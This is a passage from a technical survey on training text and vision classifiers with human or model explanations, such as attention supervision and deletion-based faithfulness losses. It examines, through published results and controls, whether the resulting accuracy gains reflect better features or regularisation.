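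The measurements of reliance are also indirect. Each attribution method makes its own approximations, and they could all miss the same change. Ferreira and colleagues did check that the methods identify words that matter to the prediction. They removed words or kept only the highest-scoring ones, and DecompX and ALTI performed best. But they ran this check on the model trained on labels alone, and a method that is accurate for an ordinary model may be less accurate for one whose attention was supervised. A more direct experiment would delete the rationale words from the test sentences and compare how much confidence the guided and unguided models lose.

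The explanations in this experiment came from human labels, and a teacher model's explanations could lead to a different result. Human rationales can conflict with the task when a classifier needs words that nobody marked. A teacher's attention comes from a network that already performs the task well. A student with the same architecture can satisfy both losses completely by computing everything as the teacher does, so it should not have to give up accuracy to match the teacher's attention closely. But it can still match that attention in the top layer while gathering its evidence differently in the lower layers, as the models trained on human rationales seem to have done.

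The comparison between guided and non-guided methods would also work for students trained to match a teacher's attention. A researcher could compute DecompX scores for the teacher and for students trained with and without its attention, then see which student's scores are closer to the teacher's. If the attention loss brought the attention maps closer together but not the DecompX scores, the student would have learned little about the basis of the teacher's predictions. The comparison would also need an independently trained teacher as a control.

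Among students that learn from a teacher's explanations, the image classifiers trained on Waterbirds come closest to a check of whether explanations show what the model uses, because swapping the image backgrounds directly tested what the classifiers relied on. But their heatmaps did not come from attention, so the result does not apply to top-layer attention in a text model.

SMaT's explanations fall in between, because they combine attention heads from several layers. A loss on them can reach parts of the network that a loss on the top layer does not. Ferreira and colleagues suggest a similar way of learning which layers and heads to supervise. Like rollout, such a loss would ignore the value vectors. If the selection is trained only for accuracy, it may again favour the heads that can match the explanation with the least effect on the prediction.

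## Why accuracy improves when it does

Adding a loss on attention sometimes raises a transformer's accuracy even when the model still relies on much the same words as before. The usual explanation for such gains is that supervision teaches the model to use the right features. For example, a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative could rely on the word "enchanting" or on the name of an actor who appears mostly in well-reviewed films. More reviews with the same pattern would not teach it which to use, but highlighting "enchanting" would. The model should then be more accurate on reviews of bad films with that actor.

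If this is right, the gains should be largest on test data where the misleading pattern no longer holds, and highlights on random words should produce none. But an explanation loss could also raise accuracy in other ways. It may act as a regulariser, keeping the model from fitting its training data too closely, in which case it would hardly matter which words were highlighted. Or it may just supply extra information about the task, which would help when training examples are few but add little when there are enough for the model to learn the same information from them.

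### Natural language inference

*Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference* (Stacey, Belinkov and Rei, 2021) reported early gains that fit the usual account. Each example in natural language inference pairs a premise with a hypothesis that the premise may imply, contradict or leave open. A known weakness of the datasets is that a model can guess many labels from the hypothesis alone.

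The training set was e-SNLI, which has about 550,000 sentence pairs. Annotators explained the pairs' labels in writing and with highlights. In one pair, the premise describes a wet dog swimming, and the hypothesis is that a dog is sleeping in his bed. The annotator wrote that a dog cannot be sleeping while he swims, so the target attention falls on "dog", "sleeping" and "swims". Stacey and colleagues applied a squared-error loss to the last-layer attention of BERT's classification token. They supervised each head separately to find the three that helped most, and supervising those three worked better than supervising all twelve.

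The table gives accuracy in per cent. The first two columns are averages over 25 random seeds. For the last column, the researchers shuffled the target attention among the words of each sentence.

| Test set | Labels only | With explanations | With shuffled explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (same source as the training data) | 89.77 | 90.17 | 89.50 |
| SNLI-hard (pairs that a hypothesis-only model gets wrong) | 79.36 | 80.15 | 78.84 |
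| MNLI (other kinds of text, average of two sets) | 72.40 | 73.28 | 71.37 |
| HANS (pairs on which simple syntactic shortcuts fail) | 56.83 | 58.42 | – |
| ANLI (deliberately difficult pairs) | 31.81 | 31.41 | – |

The gains are small, but except on ANLI they are larger on the harder and less familiar datasets, as the usual account predicts. The gain on HANS is no longer significant after correcting for tests on seven datasets. Training with shuffled explanations lowered accuracy, so a general regularising effect cannot explain the improvement.

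The control also shows that the choice of words mattered, not just the extra attention to the premise. With all twelve heads supervised, the share of attention on the premise and the marker after it rose from 23 to 51 per cent. When Stacey and colleagues shuffled the target within each sentence, which kept the premise's share of it the same, accuracy still fell.

The reason the annotators' words helped is less certain. With three heads supervised, the share of attention on nouns rose from 28 to 44 per cent and the share on punctuation fell from 14 to 8. A shuffled target sends some attention back to full stops and articles, so the model may have gained from the annotators' particular choices, or only from a general push towards nouns and verbs. Marking random nouns and verbs in each sentence would have distinguished between these explanations.

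The benefit also shrank with a stronger model. The accuracy of DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT, rose from 92.59 to 92.69 per cent on SNLI. The gain was statistically significant and gave the best published result on the dataset at the time, but it amounts to one more correct answer in a thousand.

### Larger gains on unfamiliar data

*ER-Test*, a 2022 study, reported much larger gains. Joshi and colleagues trained BigBird on film reviews from SST or on e-SNLI, then tested it on other datasets for the same tasks. The table shows some of their results, averaged over three seeds, with accuracy for sentiment and F1 for inference.

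| Training | SST | Amazon | Yelp | Movies | e-SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 94.2 | 90.7 | 92.1 | 89.8 ± 6.8 | 76.2 | 46.2 |
| Attention, absolute error | 93.9 | 92.2 | 94.8 | 96.2 ± 2.0 | 76.9 | 50.3 |
| Input × gradient, absolute error | 94.1 | 92.0 | 94.6 | 95.5 ± 1.3 | 78.8 | 52.4 |
| Input × gradient, order loss | 94.4 | 89.5 | 88.0 | 84.5 ± 10.2 | 79.1 | 55.3 |

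Joshi and colleagues concluded that the explanation loss has little effect on familiar data but can help greatly on unfamiliar data. The sentiment results support the claim about familiar data better than the inference results do, since the best setting gained nearly three points on e-SNLI, the familiar dataset for inference. The order loss gave the highest scores in inference but the lowest on three of the sentiment datasets, so results on one task would not have shown which loss to use for the other.

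They also tested the models on contrast sets, in which people had edited test examples to change the correct answer. A model that relies on an actor's name would give the same answer before and after such an edit. With attention supervision using the absolute error, the share of IMDb reviews that the model classified correctly in both versions rose from 73.9 to 81.3 per cent. On a contrast set for inference, the corresponding share rose only from 16.8 to 18.0 per cent.

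The sentiment lexicon lists about 170,000 words and phrases, and matching it against the training sentences requires no annotation of individual reviews. Supervising attention with lexicon highlights and the absolute error gave accuracies of 91.7 per cent on Amazon, 94.7 on Yelp and 94.3 on Movies, close to the results with rationales for individual sentences. The useful information may therefore have been mostly about which words generally express sentiment, and the reasons for particular labels may have added little.

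Training on labels alone had a standard deviation of 6.8 on Movies, so at least one of the three runs went badly, which makes any steadier method look good by comparison. Using 15 seeds and the same pretrained model, Ferreira and colleagues later found that attention supervision improved results on Movies by about two points instead of six, and that the gain did not depend on the model relying more on the rationale words. *ER-Test* remains good evidence that an explanation loss can make training more dependable, but it is much weaker evidence for the usual explanation of why.

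### Random cues in visual question answering

The most direct challenge to that account came from visual question answering, in which a model answers a question about a photograph. Models often answer from the question alone. If nearly all bananas in the training pictures are yellow, a model can learn to answer "yellow" to any question about a banana's colour without using the picture. The VQA-CPv2 dataset exposes this because the common answers to each type of question differ between the training and test sets.

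Two earlier methods, HINT and SCR, had raised accuracy on this dataset by 8 to 10 points. Both train a model's gradients to agree with human cues about which image regions matter. HINT penalises the model for ranking the regions differently from people. SCR only requires the important regions to influence the correct answer more than unimportant ones do, and to influence it more than they influence wrong answers. The designers of these methods attributed the gains to better visual grounding, meaning that the model bases its answers on the relevant part of the image.

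Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, repeated the training with useless cues. They made the "irrelevant" cues by inverting the human importance scores, so the loss rewarded attention to regions where people had not looked. They made the random cues by drawing a random score for each region. In one version they drew new scores every epoch (pass through the data), so the model had no stable pattern to learn. The table gives average accuracy over five runs. VQAv2 is a related dataset with similar answers in training and validation.

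| Cues | HINT, VQA-CPv2 training | HINT, VQA-CPv2 test | HINT, VQAv2 validation | SCR, VQA-CPv2 training | SCR, VQA-CPv2 test | SCR, VQAv2 validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.0 | 40.1 | 64.4 | 84.0 | 40.1 | 64.4 |
| Human | 73.9 | 48.2 | 61.3 | 75.9 | 49.1 | 61.3 |
| Irrelevant | 71.2 | 48.0 | 60.3 | 75.7 | 49.2 | 59.1 |
| Random, fixed | 72.0 | 48.1 | 59.5 | 70.0 | 49.1 | 61.4 |
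| Random, redrawn every epoch | 71.9 | 48.1 | 59.4 | 69.6 | 49.2 | 61.5 |

On the VQA-CPv2 test set, models trained on human cues never beat models trained on useless cues by more than 0.2 points, although every trained version beat the original model by about 8 or 9 points. A model trained on human cues and one trained on useless cues were also both right or both wrong on about 90 per cent of questions, compared with 81 to 86 per cent for a trained version and the original model.

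Shrestha and colleagues conclude that the losses improve accuracy by regularising the model. All of them make the model fit its training set less well, so it relies less on which answers were common there. This raises accuracy on the VQA-CPv2 test set, where those answers are no longer common, but lowers it on VQAv2, where they still are.

To test this, they replaced the cues with a term that simply trains the model to give every possible answer a score of zero:

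$$L = \mathrm{BCE}(p, t) + \lambda\,\mathrm{BCE}(p, 0), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial s} = (p - t) + \lambda p$$

BCE is binary cross-entropy, $p$ is the predicted score for an answer, $t$ is its target and $s$ is its logit. With $\lambda = 1$, the gradient with respect to $s$ is $2p - t$. For a correct answer that the model already scores at 0.9, the gradient is 0.8, which pushes the score down strongly. For a wrong answer scored at 0.05, it is only 0.1. Training with this loss gave 48.2 per cent accuracy on the VQA-CPv2 test set when the loss was applied to all the training data, and 48.9 per cent when it was applied to a fixed 1 per cent, without using any information about which image regions were important.

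The loss is lowest when each score is half its original target, but halving every score would leave the top answer unchanged. The accuracy gain must therefore arise before the scores reach that point, probably because training pushes hardest against the most confident answers, which include those a model can infer from the question alone.

However, the drop in training accuracy is not a good measure of the gain in test accuracy. SCR with redrawn random cues lost 14.4 points in training and gained 9.1 in the test, while the zero-score term on 1 per cent of the data lost 6.0 and gained 8.8. Human cues made the models slightly better at finding the relevant regions than useless cues did, but this did not make the models more accurate. Even with human cues, 70 per cent of HINT's correct answers depended most on a region outside the three that people considered most relevant.

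### When the content of the annotation matters

VQA-CPv2 rewards forgetting, so it is a hard place to detect any benefit from human cues. Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VISFIS*, who had not designed HINT or SCR, tested the losses of both on other datasets and looked for a method that would work with real cues and fail with random ones. Their method, Visual Feature Importance Supervision (VisFIS), adds four objectives to the ordinary loss. Let $x_e$ be the image with only the regions that people marked, and $x_u$ the image with only the others:

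- Sufficiency: the model should give the correct answer from $x_e$.
- Uncertainty: from $x_u$, the model should give every answer about the same probability.
- Invariance: the model's own attribution scores for the unmarked regions should be close to zero.
- Alignment: the attribution scores should have a high cosine similarity to the human ones.

The attribution scores are gradients. Ying and colleagues also tried supervising attention weights, but stopped when early experiments suggested it was ineffective. They hid a region by replacing every number in its vector with −1.

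The table shows the accuracy of UpDn, the model Shrestha and colleagues used, on test sets with shifted answer patterns. CLEVR-XAI contains computer-generated scenes with exact masks of the relevant objects, and the other two datasets contain photographs.

| Training | CLEVR-XAI | GQA | VQA-HAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 36.8 | 31.8 | 28.8 |
| Labels, with random regions hidden | 39.1 | 31.7 | 29.3 |
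| HINT's loss | 38.0 | 32.0 | 27.4 |
| SCR's loss | 37.3 | 31.6 | 28.3 |
| VisFIS | 43.8 | 34.9 | 31.2 |
| VisFIS with random annotations | 33.3 | 29.9 | 27.5 |

HINT's and SCR's losses did no better than training without annotations, consistent with Shrestha and colleagues' finding that the human cues contributed nothing to those methods. VisFIS raised accuracy on all three datasets, including on familiar test data, where its GQA accuracy rose from 51.8 to 54.8 per cent. With random annotations, it did worse than training on labels alone. Forgetting the common answers would not produce both the gain on familiar data and the drop with random annotations.

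Random annotations are a harsh control, though, because they train the model to answer from regions that may not contain the answer and to be uncertain when the relevant object is visible. Hiding random regions while training only on the correct answer is a fairer comparison for the sufficiency objective. On CLEVR-XAI this raised accuracy by 2.3 points, while hiding the regions that people had left unmarked raised it by 4.1. So more than half of this objective's benefit did not depend on human annotations. Like DeBERTa, LXMERT is a stronger model and gained less, rising from 73.8 to 74.8 per cent on the same test set.

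Ying and colleagues' results also fit poorly with the idea that accuracy rises because explanations become more like human ones. The alignment objective alone raised accuracy on the shifted CLEVR-XAI data by 4.8 points and raised the rank correlation between the model's explanations and human ones from 0.29 to 0.37. With all four objectives, accuracy rose by 7.0 points but the correlation fell to 0.23, lower than for the model trained on labels alone. Across all their UpDn models on this dataset, the correlation between accuracy and the average plausibility of explanations was 0.14 ± 0.19, so it may be zero.

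### Plausible explanations and correct answers

Ying and colleagues suspected that plausibility matters only when an explanation is faithful. They collected 4 million test predictions by these models and sorted them into three groups by the comprehensiveness and sufficiency of their explanations. In the most faithful group, the model was right about 90 per cent of the time when the explanation matched the human one as closely as possible, and about 12.5 per cent when it matched least. In the least faithful group, plausibility was almost unrelated to accuracy.

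This makes sense if a faithful explanation shows which region the model used. A model will usually be right if it used the region people consider relevant and wrong if it used another. An unfaithful explanation doesn't show what the model used, so its resemblance to a human explanation doesn't indicate whether the model is right. The result fits the usual account, but Ying and colleagues caution that the trends are "not necessarily causal".

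Plausible explanations may accompany correct answers without causing them, because nobody assigned plausible explanations to some predictions and implausible ones to others. When a question is about the only large object in a simple scene, the answer and the relevant region are both easy to find, so the picture could produce both the correct answer and the plausible explanation. The faithfulness scores add a complication because they measure changes in confidence. A prediction with a confidence of 0.3 cannot lose more than 0.3 when regions are removed, so sorting by comprehensiveness partly sorts by confidence, which is itself related to accuracy.

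The 4 million predictions also cover only about 43,000 test questions, each answered by nearly a hundred models trained in different ways. A better comparison could therefore check, for each question, whether the models with plausible and faithful explanations are the ones that answer it correctly. Even then, some models might simply be better at both explaining and answering. In the experiment with random annotations, only the annotations differed, so it shows that their content affects accuracy, but not that it does so by making explanations more plausible.

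Measures of whether a model is "right for the right reasons" did not help predict how well it would generalise. VisFIS raised accuracy on images showing only the marked regions from 48.8 to 76.7 per cent, but this is unsurprising because it trains on such images. When Ying and colleagues tried to predict a model's accuracy on shifted data from its accuracy on familiar data, the correlation was 0.863. Adding three measures of right reasons, for sufficiency, uncertainty and invariance, lowered it to 0.852.

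### Mixed results across tasks and models

Each of these studies covers one or two main tasks. Kamp and colleagues (November 2025) applied the same attention loss to 14 task versions from six datasets, using four small language models with 110 to 160 million parameters and three seeds for each combination. Two of the models, Pythia and GPT-Neo, are GPT-type models. The table gives the F1 score with attention regularisation divided by the score without it, so 1.14 means a 14 per cent improvement.

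| Task | BERT | Pythia | ModernBERT | GPT-Neo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting arguments, same topics as in training | 1.01 | 0.93 | 1.01 | 0.99 |
| Detecting arguments, new topics | 1.14 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Sentiment of film-review snippets | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 1.00 |
| Hate speech | 1.01 | 1.07 | 1.22 | 1.02 |
| Natural language inference | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Detecting whether a person is named | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.00 |

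Averaged over the three seeds, the loss improved results for 27 of the 56 combinations of task and model, about as many as one would expect by chance if it had no general effect. Kamp and colleagues judged the improvement consistent in about ten of these, half of them with BERT.

The strongest evidence for the usual account is BERT's improvement on new topics. A model trained to detect arguments about the minimum wage may learn the vocabulary of that debate instead of the signs of an argument, and highlights could correct this. BERT's F1 score on new topics rose from 0.69 to about 0.79, close to the 0.81 it reached on familiar topics without the added loss. But the other three models did worse on new topics with the same highlights, so the highlights alone can't explain BERT's gain.

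The largest ratio, ModernBERT's 1.22 on hate speech, seems to come from the loss partly repairing a weak training run. The model's F1 score was only 0.50 without the loss, compared with BERT's 0.66, and rose to about 0.61 with it. In the task of detecting a person's name, the rationale is the name itself, which is about as good a feature as possible, but BERT already scored 0.97 and had little left to gain.

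The ratio of 1.00 for BERT in natural language inference is compatible with Stacey and colleagues' result. Their improvement from 89.77 to 90.17 is a ratio of 1.004, which is too small to detect reliably with three seeds.

Annotators often disagreed about which words make a post hateful, so Kamp and colleagues compared highlighting the words that at least one annotator had marked with highlighting only those that all had marked. The broader highlights gave slightly better ratios for three of the models and the same ratio for GPT-Neo. This goes against Zhong and colleagues' advice to mark the smallest set of words that determines the label, although that advice was more about faithful attention than accuracy.

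Kamp and colleagues hoped that sufficiency would predict which rationales help, since a rationale that is enough by itself for a model to classify the text should be a good guide in training. For BERT, datasets with better sufficiency did tend to show larger gains, but with only six datasets the rank correlation of −0.49 was far from significant (p = 0.33). The other models showed weak correlations or none.

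For individual texts, the relationship was reversed. The texts with the worst sufficiency, where the model lost the most confidence without the surrounding words, were often the ones it classified correctly. This is partly because Kamp and colleagues calculate sufficiency for the correct label. In a task with two classes, a score above 0.5 means the model must be right, because the label's probability given the full text must also be above 0.5, and a score below −0.5 means it must be wrong. They observed exactly these thresholds for BERT on new topics. The score therefore depends partly on whether the model was already right, so it is a poor guide to what a model could learn from a rationale.

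### Comparing the explanations

Regularisation is the best explanation for HINT's and SCR's gains on VQA-CPv2. It probably also contributes to the steadier results on unfamiliar reviews. In the student-teacher test, even random highlights helped one weak student. Regularisation can't explain why shuffled or random annotations lowered accuracy in Stacey and colleagues' experiments and in VisFIS.

A control with random content can also contain more information than it seems to. In *Regularization Through Reasoning*, Shah, Cogill and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to rate conversations, with or without written explanations of the ratings. Explanations lowered the test loss in all 18 combinations of dataset and quality being rated. Training with some explanations made of random words also worked better than training on ratings alone, if those explanations shared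 vocabulary with the real ones. Shah and colleagues attribute this to regularisation. But if a scrambled explanation of a low rating still contains words such as "robotic" and "repetitive", the model can learn a good deal about the rating from it.

Explanations give the model extra information, which explains why gains often shrink as the training set grows, as they did for Pruthi and colleagues' student models. This account overlaps with the usual one, because knowing that "enchanting" matters is information about the task and also directs the model to a better feature. The two accounts differ over patterns that would persist with more data of the same kind. A shortage of data is unlikely to explain gains with 550,000 labelled pairs. As the usual account predicts, those gains were largest where common shortcuts fail, but they were small.

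*ER-Test* includes an experiment on scarce data that is harder to interpret. Starting from 1,000 labelled sentences, Joshi and colleagues compared ways to use more annotation time. Highlighting a labelled sentence took 110 seconds on average, and labelling a new one took 141. They report that, on average, half an hour of highlighting (16 sentences) helped about as much as 24 hours of labelling (615 sentences). They suggest that the first added labels did some harm because the new annotators labelled differently from the original ones. Even so, 16 highlighted sentences among 1,000 can hardly teach a model much about sentiment.

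More highlights did not reliably help either. On Movies, accuracy was 89.8 per cent with no rationales, 92.4, 86.2 and 89.8 per cent with rationales for a random 5, 15 and 50 per cent of the full training set, and 95.5 per cent with all of them. If each rationale added useful information, accuracy should have risen more steadily. But with three seeds and standard deviations of up to 6 points, much of the variation may be chance, as may the apparent success of the 16 highlights.

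The usual account fits best when researchers know the shortcut and design the loss to penalise it, as with the grey patch on the digits and the backgrounds in Waterbirds. Hate speech detection is a similar test in text, because classifiers tend to flag any post that mentions a group such as Muslims or gay people. Joshi and colleagues marked the group names as unimportant and trained on posts from a white-supremacist forum, using input × gradient attributions and five different distance measures. They measured bias as the difference between each group's false-alarm rate and the overall rate.

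Four of the five distances made the bias worse, even though the loss directly discouraged reliance on those words. Only the order loss reduced it, from 1.11 to 0.56 on the original forum and from 1.09 to 0.59 on posts from another site, Gab. On Gab, the order loss also raised accuracy from 89.4 to 92.8 per cent, while the other four lowered it slightly. On a third dataset, of tweets, the order loss again reduced the bias, but the differences in accuracy were too small to show whether that helped.

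## Training attention directly for faithfulness scores

Most explanation losses require a target explanation from annotators, a word list or a teacher model. Another approach uses the words that the model itself highlights. It penalises the model if its confidence stays the same when those words are deleted, or falls when only those words remain. These two tests, called comprehensiveness and sufficiency, began as ways to evaluate explanations, and here they serve as the training objective.

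Training attention for faithfulness scores looks like a more direct way to get faithful explanations than matching human highlights, which rewards plausibility. But both scores depend on how confident the model is in its predictions on texts with missing words, and training can change how the model responds to such texts.

### Four losses for one attention map

Xie, Vosoughi and Hassanpour (2024), in *IvRA*, applied the idea to attention. Their explanation is a weighted combination of a model's attention heads, as in SMaT. SMaT learns one weight for each head. IvRA also learns weights for the layers and for every feature of the queries and keys. For head $h$ and word $j$ in a text of $n$ words, it computes

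$$\psi^h_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{norm}(\omega^h_Q \odot q^h_i)\cdot \mathrm{norm}(\omega^h_K \odot k^h_j)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies element by element, $\omega^h_Q$ and $\omega^h_K$ are the feature weights, and "norm" is either softmax or sparsemax. Further learned weights combine the heads within each layer and then the layers. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, the feature weights lowered the losses most and the layer weights least.

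Two of the four losses come from the deletion scores. Let $m(x)$ be the model's probability for its predicted class and $r$ the highlighted words, here the top-scoring share of the text. Then

$$L_{\text{comp}} = \mu_c + \max\big(-\mu_c,\ \ln m(x\setminus r) - \ln m(x)\big)$$

$$L_{\text{suff}} = \mu_s + \max\big(-\mu_s,\ \ln m(x) - \ln m(r)\big)$$

The margins, $\mu_c = 1$ and $\mu_s = 0.1$, keep the losses from falling below zero. Suppose the model gives a review a 0.90 probability of being positive, which drops to 0.60 without the highlighted words and to 0.80 with only those words. The comprehensiveness loss is 1 + ln 0.60 − ln 0.90 = 0.59, and it reaches zero when the probability without the highlighted words falls to 0.33. The sufficiency loss is 0.1 + ln 0.90 − ln 0.80 = 0.22. It reaches zero only if the probability with the highlighted words alone rises to 0.995, so this loss pushes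 the model to be more confident with those words than with the whole review.

The simulatability loss follows SMaT's student-teacher procedure and has the same two parts. (The published formula lacks the minus sign on the term for the student's predictions and would reward wrong ones.)

The consistency loss asks for similar explanations $a$ and $a'$ when the model's internal representations $H$ and $H'$ of two texts are close:

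$$L_{\text{cons}} = \frac{\mathrm{KL}(a \,\|\, a')}{d(H,H') + \epsilon}$$

As written, the divergence compares the fifth word of one text with the fifth word of the other, even if the two words are unrelated. An attention map that spread its weight the same way over every text would reduce the loss to zero.

### What the scores compare

Xie and colleagues trained a separate ELECTRA model for each criterion, five times each. The table gives their results on the IMDb film reviews.

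| Source of the highlights | Trained for the score? | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, all layers | No | 0.115 ± 0.093 | 0.157 ± 0.051 |
| Attention, last layer | No | 0.115 ± 0.039 | 0.130 ± 0.018 |
| Integrated gradients | No | 0.148 ± 0.033 | 0.147 ± 0.014 |
| LIME | No | 0.139 ± 0.092 | 0.131 ± 0.009 |
| SMaT | Not stated | 0.275 ± 0.253 | 0.129 ± 0.012 |
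| IvRA, softmax | Yes | 0.323 ± 0.080 | 0.132 ± 0.038 |
| IvRA, sparsemax | Yes | 0.273 ± 0.107 | 0.040 ± 0.030 |

IvRA has the best value in both columns, but the 0.323 comes from a model trained for comprehensiveness and the 0.040 from a different model trained for sufficiency. LIME and integrated gradients were not trained for either measure.

SMaT's row is harder to interpret. Fernandes and colleagues designed SMaT to help a student model. If Xie and colleagues kept that aim, SMaT more than doubled a score it was not trained to improve. If they instead trained SMaT's head weights on the deletion losses, the row only shows that a simpler attention module does nearly as well.

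The paper calls the ± values standard errors, though an appendix table labels similar values with σ, the usual symbol for a standard deviation. SMaT's 0.253 is more plausible as a standard deviation. If it were a standard error, runs would typically have differed from their mean by more than half the scale. Either way, the data don't show that IvRA's comprehensiveness is better than SMaT's. IvRA's lead over averaged attention is about 1.7 standard errors if the ± values are standard errors and 3.8 if they are standard deviations. The sufficiency result with sparsemax is better supported, differing from SMaT's by about 2.8 standard errors even if the ± values are standard errors.

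Tuning also favours the trained methods. With Llama-2, comprehensiveness on IMDb ranged from 0.205 to 0.325 across 16 combinations of learning rate and decay, and the paper uses the highest score, 0.325, when it compares methods on that model.

Softmax does better on comprehensiveness, possibly because sparsemax gives many words a score of exactly zero. When the test deletes the top 50 per cent of words, some may then be picked arbitrarily from those tied at zero. Xie and colleagues suggest instead that softmax does better because it spreads importance over more words, but this is less likely because the test deletes the same share of words for every method.

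The simulatability results are closer together. Students agreed with the model on 94.4 per cent of reviews with IvRA and sparsemax, 92.6 per cent with SMaT and 91.1 per cent with averaged attention. The comparison has no student without explanations, so it doesn't show how much any of the explanations helped.

### Training on several criteria at once

Xie and colleagues trained models on every combination of the four losses. Models trained on several criteria did worse on each one than models trained on that criterion alone. If all four losses led towards better explanations, combining them should have helped, or at least done little harm. Consistency conflicted most with the other criteria, while simulatability and sufficiency were the most compatible.

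| Criteria in training | IMDb accuracy | SNLI accuracy | SQuAD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.4 | 91.2 | 89.9 |
| Simulatability | 95.0 | 89.8 | 89.0 |
| Comprehensiveness | 93.1 | 87.5 | 88.0 |
| Sufficiency | 95.2 | 90.3 | 89.4 |
| Consistency | 87.6 | 84.7 | 79.5 |
| All four | 91.8 | 88.5 | 83.1 |

Xie and colleagues call most of the accuracy losses minor, but on IMDb, training for comprehensiveness raised the error rate by half, from 4.6 to 6.9 per cent. The losses also show that training changed how the model makes its predictions, because accuracy would have stayed the same if training had only changed how the heads combine into an explanation.

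Training for comprehensiveness also made the explanations less like human ones. On film reviews with human rationales, the resulting explanations matched the rationales with an AUC of 0.62 (chance is 0.5), compared with 0.68 for ordinary averaged attention and 0.78 for the model trained for simulatability. A less plausible explanation may still be more faithful, so this result alone doesn't count against the method.

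### Fitting a model to its highlights

UNIREX, a framework from Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues (2022), in *UNIREX*, uses almost the same deletion losses without relying on attention. A component called the rationale extractor scores the words, and a task model makes the prediction. Their joint loss is

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha_c L_{\text{comp}} + \alpha_s L_{\text{suff}} + \alpha_p L_{\text{plaus}}$$

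The last term trains the extractor to predict human rationales. Selecting the top words is a yes-or-no choice that passes back no gradient, so when the extractor is a separate network, the deletion losses train only the task model. The procedure therefore fits the model to the explanation. This is legitimate if the model comes to rely on the highlighted words, because the highlights then describe it accurately. But the model may instead learn a special response to texts with missing words.

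As a control on the short film reviews of SST, Chan and colleagues replaced the extractor with fixed sources of highlights, including random highlights and the reverse of the human rationales. They trained the task model on the deletion losses as before.

| Source of the highlights | Deletion losses in training? | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | No | 0.119 ± 0.009 | 0.258 ± 0.031 | 93.8 |
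| Random | Yes | 0.171 ± 0.040 | 0.327 ± 0.050 | 94.1 |
| Human rationales | Yes | 0.232 ± 0.088 | 0.249 ± 0.021 | 93.8 |
| Reversed human rationales | Yes | 0.242 ± 0.010 | 0.357 ± 0.019 | 93.5 |
| Integrated gradients | Yes | 0.292 ± 0.051 | 0.171 ± 0.038 | 93.0 |
| Learned extractor, separate | Yes | 0.319 ± 0.090 | 0.167 ± 0.036 | 93.8 |
| Learned extractor, shared encoder | Yes | 0.302 ± 0.039 | 0.113 ± 0.013 | 93.7 |

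After this training, random highlights had higher comprehensiveness than integrated gradients on an ordinary model. The trained model probably became less confident whenever words were missing. It cannot have learned to rely on the randomly chosen words, since nothing in a new review shows which ones will be highlighted. Lower confidence would also explain why sufficiency was worse for the random highlights. The size of the effect is uncertain because the table has no score for random highlights on an ordinary model. The integrated gradients were also a rough version, with three steps instead of the usual fifty.

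The words that people left unmarked scored as well on comprehensiveness as the words they marked. Either the model learned to use the unmarked words or it learned to change its output when they were removed, and both would raise the score.

Requiring sufficiency as well gives some protection, because a model that loses confidence after any deletion will also lose it when only the highlighted words remain. With the shared encoder, training on comprehensiveness alone gave 0.350 for comprehensiveness, but its sufficiency score of 0.310 was worse than that of integrated gradients on the ordinary model. Training on both gave a better sufficiency score (0.113, where lower is better) than training on sufficiency alone (0.152). IvRA's mixed training, in contrast, made all the scores worse.

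Chan and colleagues also tested the SST models on other datasets. The separate extractor kept good deletion scores even on hate speech, a task the model had never learned and on which its F1 score was about 10 out of 100. They conclude that faithfulness carries over to new tasks, but the scores could also carry over if the model had learned to react to missing words. On Amazon reviews, integrated gradients after deletion training had a comprehensiveness of 0.130, hardly better than the 0.120 for random highlights, and on offensive language and irony they scored below random. Average accuracy on Amazon fell from 91 to 78 per cent with this method, with wide variation between runs, but only to 89 per cent with the separate extractor.

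### Letting the loss choose the words

*REFER* (Ghasemi Madani and Minervini, 2023) builds on UNIREX by letting the deletion losses train the extractor as well. To estimate a gradient through the top-word selection, it adds noise to the word scores and compares the words selected before and after shifting the scores slightly in the direction indicated by the loss. The extractor can then move its highlights towards words that the model already uses, instead of relying on the model to adapt.

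On e-SNLI, adding the faithfulness and plausibility losses lowered sufficiency from 0.205 to 0.059 and raised comprehensiveness from 0.243 to 0.329, both improvements, while accuracy stayed near 90 per cent. On HANS, where simple syntactic shortcuts give the wrong answer, sufficiency improved from 0.305 to 0.071 and comprehensiveness from 0.272 to 0.320, but accuracy fell from 67.1 to 66.1 per cent. The better scores do not mean that the model had found better reasons for its answers. The explanations might still be faithful, because a faithful explanation of a model that uses shortcuts would show the shortcuts.

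The scores also depend on whether the model is right. Sufficiency was 0.049 on correct predictions and a worse 0.157 on wrong ones. This may be because REFER, like UNIREX, calculates the deletion losses for the correct label, so the model learns to reach the correct answer from the highlighted words. When the full text leads it to a wrong answer, the highlighted words may not be the ones behind the mistake, and so may explain it less well, even though mistakes are often what users most want explained.

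### Court cases without rationale supervision

*Paragraph-level Rationale Extraction through Regularization* (Chalkidis, Fergadiotis and colleagues, 2021) uses 11,000 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Its model takes the facts of a case as input, selects about 30 per cent of the paragraphs as the explanation, and predicts from those alone which articles of the European Convention on Human Rights the applicants say a state has violated.

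They compared two ways to improve the selection. One trains the model to choose the paragraphs that the judges cited in their decision. The researchers call these labels silver rationales because they extracted the citations automatically and the judges cite some paragraphs only for technical reasons. The other is a constraint called singularity, which requires the selected paragraphs to give better predictions than a random selection:

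$$L_r = \big(1 - \cos(Z, Z^r)\big)\, L_g(Z, Z^r)$$

Here $Z$ marks the chosen paragraphs and $Z^r$ the random ones. $L_g$ compares the probabilities the model gives each article from the two selections, and penalises the model unless the chosen paragraphs give better predictions by a margin. The first factor weakens the penalty when the selections overlap.

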